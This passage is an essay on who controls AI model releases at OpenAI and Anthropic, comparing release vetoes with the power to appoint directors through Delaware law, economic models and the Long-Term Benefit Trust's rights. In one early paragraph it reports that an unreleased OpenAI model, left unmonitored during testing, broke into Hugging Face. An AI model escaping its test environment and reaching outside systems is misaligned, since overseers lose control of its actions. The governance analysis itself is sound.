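# Choosing directors or vetoing launches: indirect and direct control over AI releases

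## Who decides whether an AI model is released

At the leading AI developers, managers decide whether to release a new model to the public. They answer to a board of directors, which is legally in charge of the company. Two of these developers have added another body to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has traded publicly since November 2026, that body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, it is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a Safety and Security Committee that can block a model's release on safety grounds.

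The Trust acts mainly by choosing board members, while the Committee can intervene directly in a launch. How much this difference matters depends on how a model reaches the public and whose approval it needs along the way.

### From a trained model to a public launch

OpenAI's Astra is a good example because the company published its assessments as it went and the model proved to be a hard case.

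A launch is the last of several steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out three stages: research, when engineers keep the model in a sealed-off computing environment; internal deployment, when the company closely monitors the model and tests its alignment; and external deployment, when outside users get access. Things can go wrong well before the last stage. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. A control that applies only to public launches would not have covered that model.

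OpenAI tests a model's capabilities before launching it. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These risks come from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. If the results leave doubt, they can add slower work such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. The findings go into a Capabilities Report.

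After a few days of testing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1, 2026. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

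A model at the High level needs safeguards before launch, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the measure against each, the evidence that the measures work, and the risk that remains. The measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for misuse, and giving access only to trusted customers.

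The 2025 framework sets no standard for adequate safeguards at the Critical level and only requires OpenAI to halt development until it has written one. OpenAI paused work on Astra. According to Constantin, it also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment, and it made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. The September announcement came with stronger safeguards for release, and Astra has since gone on the market.

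### Who signs at OpenAI

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. It cannot make the "go/no-go" decision, which Appendix B of the OpenAI framework assigns to the chief executive or their designee. That person also decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

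The advisers are in a weak position if the chief executive disagrees with them. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Leadership can also act without the group, which the text says cannot "filibuster".

Above the chief executive, the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require the Committee's approval before a launch, and the Committee's power to block a release comes from outside the framework.

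In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, saying that most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Version 2, from April 2025, still appears to be in force in December 2026. In May OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published the same day to meet Californian and European law, refers readers back to Appendix B for the details of deployment governance. For European purposes, it also assigns oversight of these risks to the board of an Irish subsidiary. The rewrite could still change who signs off on a release, or when. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would add a checkpoint long before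 launch.

Who prepares the evidence is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. The chief executive has the same authority either way, but needs good reports to make an informed decision.

### Who signs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision on whether to release a model to both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and appears to be in force in December.

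Their approval centers on a Risk Report. Anthropic's experts draft it, colleagues check it for weaknesses, and the two signatories then decide whether the assessment is adequate and rule on any deployment plans that follow from it. They send the report and their decisions to the board and the Trust only afterwards. Under the ordinary procedure, neither body has to approve a launch, and the policy does not guarantee that they will see this report before the decision. They may well know about a planned launch beforehand, however, because the policy also requires regular briefings for the Trust, which Anthropic (2026) added in April.

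Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. If it launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving individual deployment decisions, so the officer has a role even when no Risk Report is due.

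The procedure changes in one situation. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but still want to go ahead, arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The policy's name for this reasoning is "marginal risk analysis". If it plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The Trust then holds a transaction-level decision right, meaning a right to approve, block or delay one specific act of the company.

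This right is limited because it depends on how the company characterizes its own argument, and a Risk Report based on low absolute risk would not trigger it. It is also part of a company policy, which the board can amend after consulting the Trust. Still, it goes further than OpenAI's equivalent, which requires no additional signature. OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards if a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

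Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping its own models' risks at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current policy commits it to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise the signatories weigh risks against benefits, though they remain free to pause. OpenAI's rule bars the launch of a model at the High level without sufficient safeguards, but the chief executive has the last word on what is sufficient. Both systems leave a great deal to the judgment of one or two people, so it matters who can appoint, dismiss or overrule them.

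### Where the chief executive's authority comes from

Both companies are incorporated in the US state of Delaware. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law provides that a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The board's members, called directors, act by voting together, and one director alone normally has no authority to give orders. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to run the company from day to day. The same person can be both a director and an officer.

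No board can make every decision itself, so it delegates some to officers or a committee of directors, who act on its behalf. It can take the power back, overrule an officer or appoint a new one. Anthropic's board delegates in writing, by approving a policy under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on launches.

Stockholders can elect different directors, but even one who owns most of the shares cannot, merely as an owner, order the board to launch a product or hold one back. Section 141(a) allows exceptions, which a company can write into its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that sets out its basic rules. An outside body therefore needs a special legal basis to stop a particular launch, while choosing directors is the ordinary way to control a corporation.

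A company can divide the power to elect directors unevenly by issuing more than one class of stock, with different rights to votes and profits. Delaware law allows a class whose holder elects particular directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a Class T share, which lets it elect and remove certain directors but gives it no claim on the company's profits.

Every director, including those the Trust elects, owes the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty to make decisions with proper care and to put the company's interests before private ones. The Trust can elect and remove these directors, but it cannot dictate their votes.

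Directors of an ordinary corporation are expected to serve the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that name a public benefit in their certificates of incorporation. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. This allows a board to postpone a profitable launch but rarely requires it to do so. The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, so members of the public who fear a model's effects cannot.

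The Trust is a purpose trust, an unusual legal form in which trustees must use what they hold to serve a goal. An ordinary trust instead has beneficiaries, for whom the trustees look after property and who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The Trust's main holding is the Class T share, and its goal matches Anthropic's public benefit. This form allows control over board seats to be given to people who gain nothing when the share price rises.

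### The chain from appointment to launch

Put together, the law and the companies' own policies produce a chain of authority:

appointing body → directors → chief executive → launch

Appointment power is the right to elect, remove and replace directors, but not to vote on the company's individual decisions. At Anthropic, the Trust uses it to fill most of the board. The board chooses the chief executive and approves the release policy, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer sign off on releases together. Trustees who object to a launch ordinarily have to work through the directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. But if a Risk Report relies on marginal risk, the company needs the Trust's approval to go ahead.

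A release veto is the right to stop or delay the launch of a particular model after the chief executive has decided to release it but before it reaches the public. The OpenAI Foundation holds this power through its Safety and Security Committee. It also appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating company, so it has both direct and indirect control over releases.

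## Choosing the decision-makers and making the decision: two forms of control

The two forms of control differ most clearly when managers want to launch a model and the overseeing body objects.

A body that holds a release veto can stop a launch without anyone else's agreement. The veto doesn't let it order a launch, redesign the safeguards or choose what the company builds next. If the body says nothing, the launch is blocked under rules that require its consent, but can go ahead under rules that only let it object by a deadline.

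If the body holds appointment power, the launch goes ahead unless the directors stop it. A body that can elect directors but not remove them has to wait for a term to end to replace them, and one that can remove a director but not fill the seat may only weaken the board. The body also needs to fill a majority of the seats before it can expect a decision to go its way.

Advice, such as that of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, is weaker than the power to choose directors or veto launches, because the chief executive can ignore it. A notice right lets its holder hear of a planned act beforehand but not stop it, so its usefulness depends on what the holder can do with the warning. A trustee who learns of a launch a month ahead can talk to the directors before it happens, instead of only judging them afterwards.

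The power to give binding instructions would be stronger than a veto, because its holder could order a launch or dictate its terms as well as forbid it. The right to elect a director does not include that power.

### Why nobody can order a director how to vote

Under Delaware law, each director must use independent judgment. In the strict version of this rule given by Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014), a director cannot hand over a decision to some of the stockholders or defer to their wishes.

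Laster, who is also a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, applied the rule in April 2026 in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco*, where holders of preferred stock challenged a financing plan. Under the opinion, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Fiduciary Duties*, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they put the interests of the group that appointed them ahead of those of the corporation and its stockholders as a whole. *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Duties of Blockholder Directors* (2026) notes that the analysis extends to directors appointed by the holders of a class of stock. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors in this way.

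A director elected by the trust can still vote against a profitable launch. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against other interests, and Wachtell Lipton (2026) reports a July ruling that they must do so even when approving a change of control. A director can therefore properly vote "no" because of the danger to the public, but not because the trustees ordered it.

The trustees may try to persuade directors. Independent directors may consult stockholders, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule*, which covers another recent Chancery case, *DSM HoldCo v. Demoulas*. A director may properly vote with the trustees after hearing their worries, checking the evidence and agreeing with them. But a director who promises in advance to vote however the trustees decide has given up the judgment the law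 requires, even though the vote would look the same from outside.

### How the choice of directors reaches a launch

The most direct route is to choose the people who make the decision. Directors differ in how much evidence they want before a launch, and trustees can pick the ones who want more. This works even if the trustees know nothing about the model, and it extends to the choice of chief executive. *Lehrman v. Cohen*, a Delaware case from 1966, involved a company with a class of stock that had no share in the profits and existed only to prevent deadlock between two groups of directors. In October 1964 the company's board elected a new president by three votes to two, and the seat filled by that stock decided the outcome.

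The threat of removal gives directors who want to keep their seats a reason to avoid votes the trustees would hold against them. The board can influence the chief executive in the same way, and Delaware courts give boards wide discretion over such removals. In *Demoulas*, as Akin Gump explain, the court protected a board's decisions to suspend and then dismiss its chief executive, since directors need only act in good faith and with a rational business purpose.

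Managers also change their plans before anyone votes. They may never propose a launch if they expect the board to refuse it or to dismiss them over it. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) calls this influence on behaviour "effective accountability", as distinct from the formal right to keep or replace someone. It leaves no record, so votes alone can't show whether a board that has never blocked a launch is so strong that managers bring it only safe models or so weak that they ignore it. The same is true of a committee that has never used its veto.

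### Selecting good directors or punishing bad ones

Choosing good people and punishing bad decisions can conflict. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999, Fearon (2012) treats one person as accountable to another if the first is obliged to act on the second's behalf and the second can reward or sanction the first for it. Boards and stockholders are among the chapter's examples.

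When candidates differ in quality, voters use elections to select politicians, and they punish poor results only to the extent that those results suggest a poor politician. This holds even if voters have threatened to remove any politician whose results fall below a standard, set at the level that would get the most effort. By election day, removing the incumbent can't undo the damage, so voters can only choose who would do better next term. If the incumbent still looks better than the challenger, sensible voters will keep her, and she can foresee this.

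Some invented numbers show what this means for trustees. Say a careful director lets a bad launch through with probability 0.4 and a careless one with probability 0.7. The trustees start out 80% confident that a sitting director is careful, and they think a replacement would be careful with probability 0.6. The director then backs a launch that turns out badly. By Bayes' rule, the trustees' confidence falls to

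(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70

That is still better than the replacement, so the trustees keep the director. After a second bad launch the figure is about 0.57, and the trustees should replace the director. A director who can do this calculation knows that one bad launch won't lead to dismissal.

Trying to fix this with stronger discipline has its own drawback. In the model that Ashworth and colleagues use, voters see results but not effort or ability. If extra effort helps weak officials more than strong ones, pressure narrows the gap between their results, and voters learn less about which officials are good. The same could easily happen in a boardroom. A director who understands AI well gains little from spending another weekend on the test results, while one who doesn't may gain a lot. If both work hard because the trustees are watching, the trustees may not be able to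 tell which one to keep.

Maskin and Tirole also warn in *The Politician and the Judge* that officials who face re-election may pander to the public. A director might likewise neglect duller problems that matter more and push instead for delays that the trustees will notice.

More recent work is more favorable to replacement as a tool. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models an endless series of terms in which voters can only keep or replace the incumbent. Some politicians always make an effort, while opportunists do so only when it benefits them. If effort is not too burdensome, results are easy to interpret and politicians are patient, even opportunists may work hard in every term. But shirking can also recur under these conditions, because voters sometimes replace incumbents with good records. If conditions are too unfavorable to keep opportunists working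 hard in every term, every equilibrium eventually settles on a good politician whom voters never replace.

Trustees who meet a few times a year probably can't judge directors' work very precisely, so the poor conditions may fit their situation better. In that case they should expect little from threats and more from patiently replacing people. But in the model, replacement works only eventually, after any number of bad terms, and a company launching dangerous systems may not be able to tolerate many.

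### Formal and real authority

A veto is a right to decide, but it is of little use to a holder who doesn't understand the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens.

In their model an agent looks into several possible projects and recommends one to a principal, who has the final say. The principal investigates too, and learns enough to judge with probability *E*. The agent learns enough with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. An uninformed one accepts the agent's recommendation, which on average gives her only a fraction α of that value. Her expected payoff is

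*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of investigating

The first term covers the cases in which she really decides. In the second she has the formal right, but the agent decides.

The two forms of control affect different parts of this formula. A release veto lets its holder overrule a decision, which helps in the share *E* of cases where the holder knows enough to use it. Appointment power mainly affects α, how closely the agent's preferences match the principal's. Aghion and Tirole hold α fixed but mention recruitment as one way to raise it. Trustees who choose directors, who in turn choose a chief executive, can raise α this way, which also improves decisions the trustees never hear about.

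*E* falls when a principal has too many decisions to supervise, because it spends less time on each. Urgency also lowers *E*. The shorter a product's commercial life, the more each day of checking costs, and the more likely the principal is to approve after a cursory look. Aghion and Tirole also observe that company directors who wait for the finished annual report to get involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. A safety committee that first sees the evidence a few days before launch would be in much the same position.

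A veto can reduce how much information its holder receives. A subordinate who expects to be well informed, and whose aims are far from his superior's, has a reason to keep quiet, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. Managers who see a committee as an obstacle therefore have a motive to give it only the minimum information, while managers who share its aims may tell it more.

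The rubber stamp in Aghion and Tirole's basic model depends on the principal doing better, on average, by accepting the agent's proposal than by doing nothing. That may not hold for AI, where a committee that fears a catastrophe might reasonably refuse whatever it doesn't understand. A footnote in the paper considers a similar case, in which one project would leave the principal worse off than no project at all. Even without information of her own, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out, though this only works if she can verify the evidence. Still, a committee that makes managers prove their case can gain a lot from a veto without matching their expertise.

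### Take it or leave it

Even a well-informed veto-holder has limited choice, because someone else writes the proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level fixed by law. The officials want as much spending as possible, so they propose the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fall-back. The worse the fall-back is for voters, the larger the budget officials can get. If rejection means no money for schools, voters will accept a budget well above the one they would have chosen.

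The same logic applies to a launch. Suppose releases are rated from 0 (no release) to 10 (unrestricted release). The safety committee's ideal is 4, perhaps access for vetted customers with heavy monitoring, and it dislikes departures in either direction equally. If refusal means 0, which is 4 points from its ideal, the committee will accept anything up to 8, which is no further away. Managers who want the widest release will therefore propose 8, and the committee will approve twice the openness it wanted, even though it has a veto and fully understands the proposal.

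Now suppose the company may give a few trusted customers access, at level 3, without asking the committee. Refusing a larger release then leaves the committee only 1 point from its ideal, so the most it will accept is 5. It has given up control over small releases but gained more control over the large one. Romer and Rosenthal find that most voters may likewise be better off when officials can raise some tax without a vote, a result they call seemingly perverse.

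In their model, the law sets the fall-back. Oregon, for instance, let school districts spend up to a limit based on their 1916 budgets, plus 6% a year, before they had to ask the voters. Managers at an AI company can change the fall-back themselves. Each time they announce a launch date or sign up customers, they make refusal worse for everyone, including the committee. But if the committee's ideal is 0, the managers have no bargaining power, because the committee prefers refusal to any proposal. A veto is therefore strongest when its holder thinks the company should not release the AI model in any form.

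The take-it-or-leave-it offer is also a simplification. Romer and Rosenthal model a single vote, whereas a committee can reject one plan and wait for another with better safeguards, which helps if it can tolerate the delay. A board can also order a different plan itself. Directors are therefore less constrained than a veto-holder, although they too mostly choose among options that managers have drafted.

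### Ten launches a year

For example, a company might launch ten models a year, two of which should be held back. If its current board catches each bad launch with probability 0.3, it catches 0.6 a year on average.

A veto-holder blocks each bad launch with probability 0.7 and each good one with probability 0.1. If there are two bad launches and eight good ones a year, the veto-holder blocks on average 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 bad launches and 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 good ones a year.

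Alternatively, an appointing body brings in new directors, who raise the board's catch rate from 0.3 to 0.6, but only after nine months. The board catches 2 × (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.75 bad launches in the first year and 1.2 in each later year. For simplicity, this example assumes, rather generously, that directors never block a good launch.

The table also covers a veto-holder who depends on managers for information. If the managers pass on the decisive evidence about a bad model, the veto-holder catches it with probability 0.7, as before; otherwise the launch goes ahead.

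| | Bad launches caught, first year | Bad launches caught, each later year | Good launches blocked a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present board | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| New directors | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Veto, full information | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Veto, evidence on 70% of bad models | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| Veto, evidence on 50% of bad models | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With full information, the veto stops more bad launches than choosing directors does in every year, and almost twice as many in the first. From the second year on, it stops only 0.2 more bad launches a year and blocks 0.8 more good ones, so it is the better choice only if releasing a bad model does more than four times as much harm as holding back a good one. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon easily meets that condition, but one that gives some customers poor advice may not.

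The ranking changes when the veto-holder is poorly informed. If the veto-holder has the decisive evidence on only 70% of the bad models, the veto catches more bad launches than the new directors in the first year and fewer afterwards. At 50%, it catches fewer from the start. The new directors catch a total of 3.15 bad launches over the first three years, and the veto-holder needs the decisive evidence on at least three-quarters of the bad models to match them.

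This result assumes that directors see more than the veto-holder does, but both may depend on the same managers for information. If both get the decisive evidence only half the time, the number the directors later catch drops to 0.6 a year, and the veto-holder again catches more, at 0.7. The case for appointment therefore depends on directors using their power to replace managers who hide things, which the veto-holder lacks and some directors will be reluctant to use.

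The averages also don't show how often at least one bad launch gets through. Even with full information, the veto-holder has a 51% chance of missing at least one of the year's two bad launches. For the new directors in a later year, the chance is 64%. If the company had both checks and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that at least one bad launch got past both would fall to about 23%. It would be higher if both worked from the same flawed report, because their mistakes would then be related.

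### Standards that slip a little each time

The example treats each launch as plainly good or plainly bad. Standards could instead slip gradually, with no single launch that looks worth blocking.

Suppose each of ten launches carries 10% more risk than the one before, and a committee vetoes any launch whose risk is more than 25% above the previous one's. The committee would approve all ten, and by the tenth the risk would be about 2.6 times the level before the first launch. If it had compared each launch with that starting level instead, it would have vetoed the third, whose risk was 33% higher.

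Much of the problem here comes from the choice of yardstick, but the veto also has a weakness of its own. To block the third model, the committee must refuse something barely riskier than the second, which it has just approved, and managers will point this out. Blocking is also expensive. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which an agent goes ahead and a superior can reverse the decision only at a high cost, so she steps in only when the loss is large. They add that a superior may deliberately build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, to avoid discouraging initiative. Either habit would let all ten launches pass, since each increase in risk is too small to justify intervening.

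Comparisons between companies could have the same effect. Under certain conditions, both OpenAI and Anthropic may consider rivals' models when deciding whether to launch their own. If each firm's latest release becomes part of the other's baseline, the baseline can shift without anyone deciding to change it.

Appointment power looks better suited to this problem, because trustees judge directors on a whole record. They can see that ten defensible votes add up to a much lower standard, ask candidates what level of risk they would accept, and elect people who will restore the old standard. But changing the board takes time. If the trustees notice the slide at the third launch and new directors take nine months to have an effect, another seven or eight launches go out first, enough to complete the slide. The new board can still tighten the rules for the eleventh model, but it can't easily recall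 the first ten.

The trustees may not notice the standard slipping. If none of the ten launches causes a visible accident, each one looks like evidence of good judgment, and trustees who judge by results will grow more confident in the directors who allowed the slide. Like the committee, trustees need a fixed written standard to compare launches with. A company could also require an outside body's consent before it changes that standard. This would also be a transaction-level decision right, but over one act that governs many launches. The outside body would catch a slide that managers wrote into the policy, but would miss one that came from managers reading the same words a little more loosely each time.

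## What Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can and cannot do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exercises power almost entirely by choosing directors. Its single Class T share lets it choose most of the board and carries hardly any other vote. Anthropic has also given the trustees weaker rights. They receive advance notice of some actions and advise on others, and in one situation a risk assessment requires their approval. Some of these rights are in the charter (the certificate of incorporation), and others are in company policy, which the board can change more easily.

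### The 2021 committee and the 2023 trust

Anthropic planned for a body like the Trust in its first year. According to the company's 2023 account of the design, the documents for its first large investment round, in 2021, included a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic worked with lawyers and law professors to find weaknesses in the arrangement, and the committee became a trust.

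Under the 2023 design, the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The timing depended on dates and on how much money the company had raised, but the trustees would elect a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic said it phased in this power because it thought a young company does better with few people to satisfy, and because it wanted a chance to correct an untested design. It also created a separate board seat for its newer investors.

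Anthropic gave the trustees the power to choose directors but no veto over launches because it wanted to change directors' incentives while leaving the board in charge. In an ordinary corporation, stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares, so directors have several reasons to favor stockholders and few to favor the public. Anthropic cited deploying a particular AI system as an example of a decision in which the board could weigh the public's interests. The trustees were meant to ensure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to market.

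Anthropic also wrote that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or in "our ordinary commercial strategy". That expectation doesn't stop trustees from objecting to a launch.

### What the Class T share carries

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who together make up a majority of the authorized members of the board. The Class T share otherwise has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and it has no economic rights. The company had used the same wording three weeks earlier in the first public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company must file a registration statement, which sets out the rights of each class of stock, before it sells shares to the US public. Anthropic's took effect on November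 18, 2026, the day after the amendment, and trading was due to start the next day (Anthropic, 2026).

The trustees don't vote on the remaining directors or on stockholder proposals. The co-founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on those questions. Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each but give them no say over the Trust's seats. They bought 1.127 billion of these shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this money did not buy them ordinary control over the company's direction.

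In September 2026, Anthropic merged the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one. This did not change the Trust's power, because the Trust still holds the whole class.

The Trust probably keeps at least one other vote. Section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's corporate law gives holders of a class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change that class's special rights. An amendment cutting the number of Class T directors would normally require such a vote. The word "generally" in the company's description also leaves room for exceptions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

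The Trust's power to remove directors could affect a launch sooner than its power to elect them. If a Trust-elected director refuses to oppose a launch, the trustees can remove that director and elect someone else. They can't remove the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose board seat depends on the general vote and whose job depends on the board.

Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where its shares trade. The term refers to the power to elect directors, not to running the business. According to the Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?* (KSL), the Trust's majority of board seats gives Anthropic this status, which exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. A rule meant for companies with a dominant owner has thus given a manager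 a formal role in choosing board candidates, though the Trust still elects its own directors.

### Counting votes on a seven-seat board

By October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who held them under the charter of that time:

- The Trust had four seats. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, held three of them. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.
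- Holders of common stock had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei.
- Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi.

Anthropic confirmed that the Trust appointed Narasimhan. The company did not say who chose Liddell, but loops inferred that it was the Trust because no other seat was left.

The Trust elects four of the board's seven directors, a bare majority. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer already have authority to release a model, so directors who object have to pass a motion to stop it. If the other three directors support the launch, all four Trust-elected directors must vote to stop it. If one of those four seats is empty, the vote ties three to three, the motion fails, and the launch goes ahead.

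The empty seat can lower the chance that the board stops a dangerous launch. As an invented example, suppose each Trust-elected director would vote to stop a particular dangerous launch with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that the motion passes.

| Other directors voting to stop the launch | All four Trust seats filled | One Trust seat empty |
|---|---|---|
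| None | 41% | 0% |
| One | 82% | 51% |
| Two | 97% | 90% |

The vacancy does the most harm when the other directors firmly support management, which is also when the public most needs the Trust's directors. In practice, the Trust's directors would not vote independently, because they read the same reports and talk to one another. If they always voted alike, the 41% would rise to 80%, but the 0% would not change, because three votes out of six are not a majority.

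As loops describes, the September 2026 charter also let the chief executive break a tied board vote, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. This made little difference to a motion to stop a launch he had approved, because a tie would have defeated the motion anyway.

The chief executive's power to break ties mattered more when managers needed the board to approve something. With one Trust seat empty, he and two allies could have loosened the Responsible Scaling Policy even if every Trust-elected director objected. The vote would have been tied, and he would have broken the tie in his own favor. Without that power, the proposal would have failed.

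It is unclear whether the tie-break rule survived the offering, but the offering did change how the other three seats are filled. Under the registration statement, stockholders as a whole vote on all the directors outside the Trust's group, so the preferred holders' separate right to a seat appears to have ended.

The vacancy probably lasted at least until shortly before the offering. The Reuters report of October 27 names Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell as board members but no fourth director elected by the Trust. Anthropic's *Announcements* list no new director between the first public filing and November 10, when the company began presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic could have filled the seat without a separate announcement, or after that date. If it is still empty, the trustees can restore their majority and make a tie much less likely by electing a fourth director.

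If most of the co-founders leave and their Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, KSL reported. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors from this kind of board only for cause, such as misconduct. A cautious or careless vote would rarely qualify as cause. The value of the Trust's right to remove directors would then depend on whether the charter lifts that limit for Class T directors.

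### Notice, reports and advice

The Class T share also came with what Anthropic in 2023 called "protective provisions," which require only that the Trust receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. In venture capital, protective provisions usually go further and bar a company from taking certain actions without its investors' consent.

Two of these acts, according to loops, were transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The charter required the company to tell the Trust in advance, presumably so that the trustees could work through their directors to prevent a transfer they disliked. Transferring a model would normally mean handing it to someone else, for example by giving another company a copy. Customers who use Claude over the internet never receive a copy, so an ordinary launch probably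 would not count as a transfer. These details describe the charter before the offering, and Anthropic may have changed them since.

It would be more useful for trustees to receive the safety evidence before each launch. An Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that they do, in the form of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports. (OpenAI's documents have almost the same names.) The employee considered this meaningful oversight and described the Trust as a backstop rather than a group that manages the company from day to day.

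That is credible evidence of what the company did at the time, but it doesn't establish a right. The two reports belong to an earlier version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The current version relies on the Risk Report, which Anthropic doesn't have to send to the Trust until after the decision. Anthropic may still share drafts sooner. If it stopped, the trustees would have to rely on their regular briefings to learn of a problem in time.

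The Trust's right to be consulted on changes to the policy is also only advisory. But as the employee pointed out, the Trust elects most of the board that approves those changes, so the trustees' advice is harder to ignore.

Trustees can reportedly also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. An outside reviewer could notice a test that the managers had left out. But nothing suggests that the company has to delay a launch until the review is finished.

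The Trust's broadest channel of influence is general advice. Anthropic describes the Trust's work as choosing directors and advising the board and leadership on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) gives a similar account. When Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the economist Ben Bernanke had become a trustee, it described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". For an ordinary launch, that check consists of advice and the choice of directors, and doesn't include a veto over the release.

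The board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members in late October were Narasimhan and Liddell. If loops is right about Liddell, the Trust elected both. The committee may be the trustees' best way to learn the details of a launch, because its members are directors and can demand documents from management.

### Which decisions need the Trust's consent

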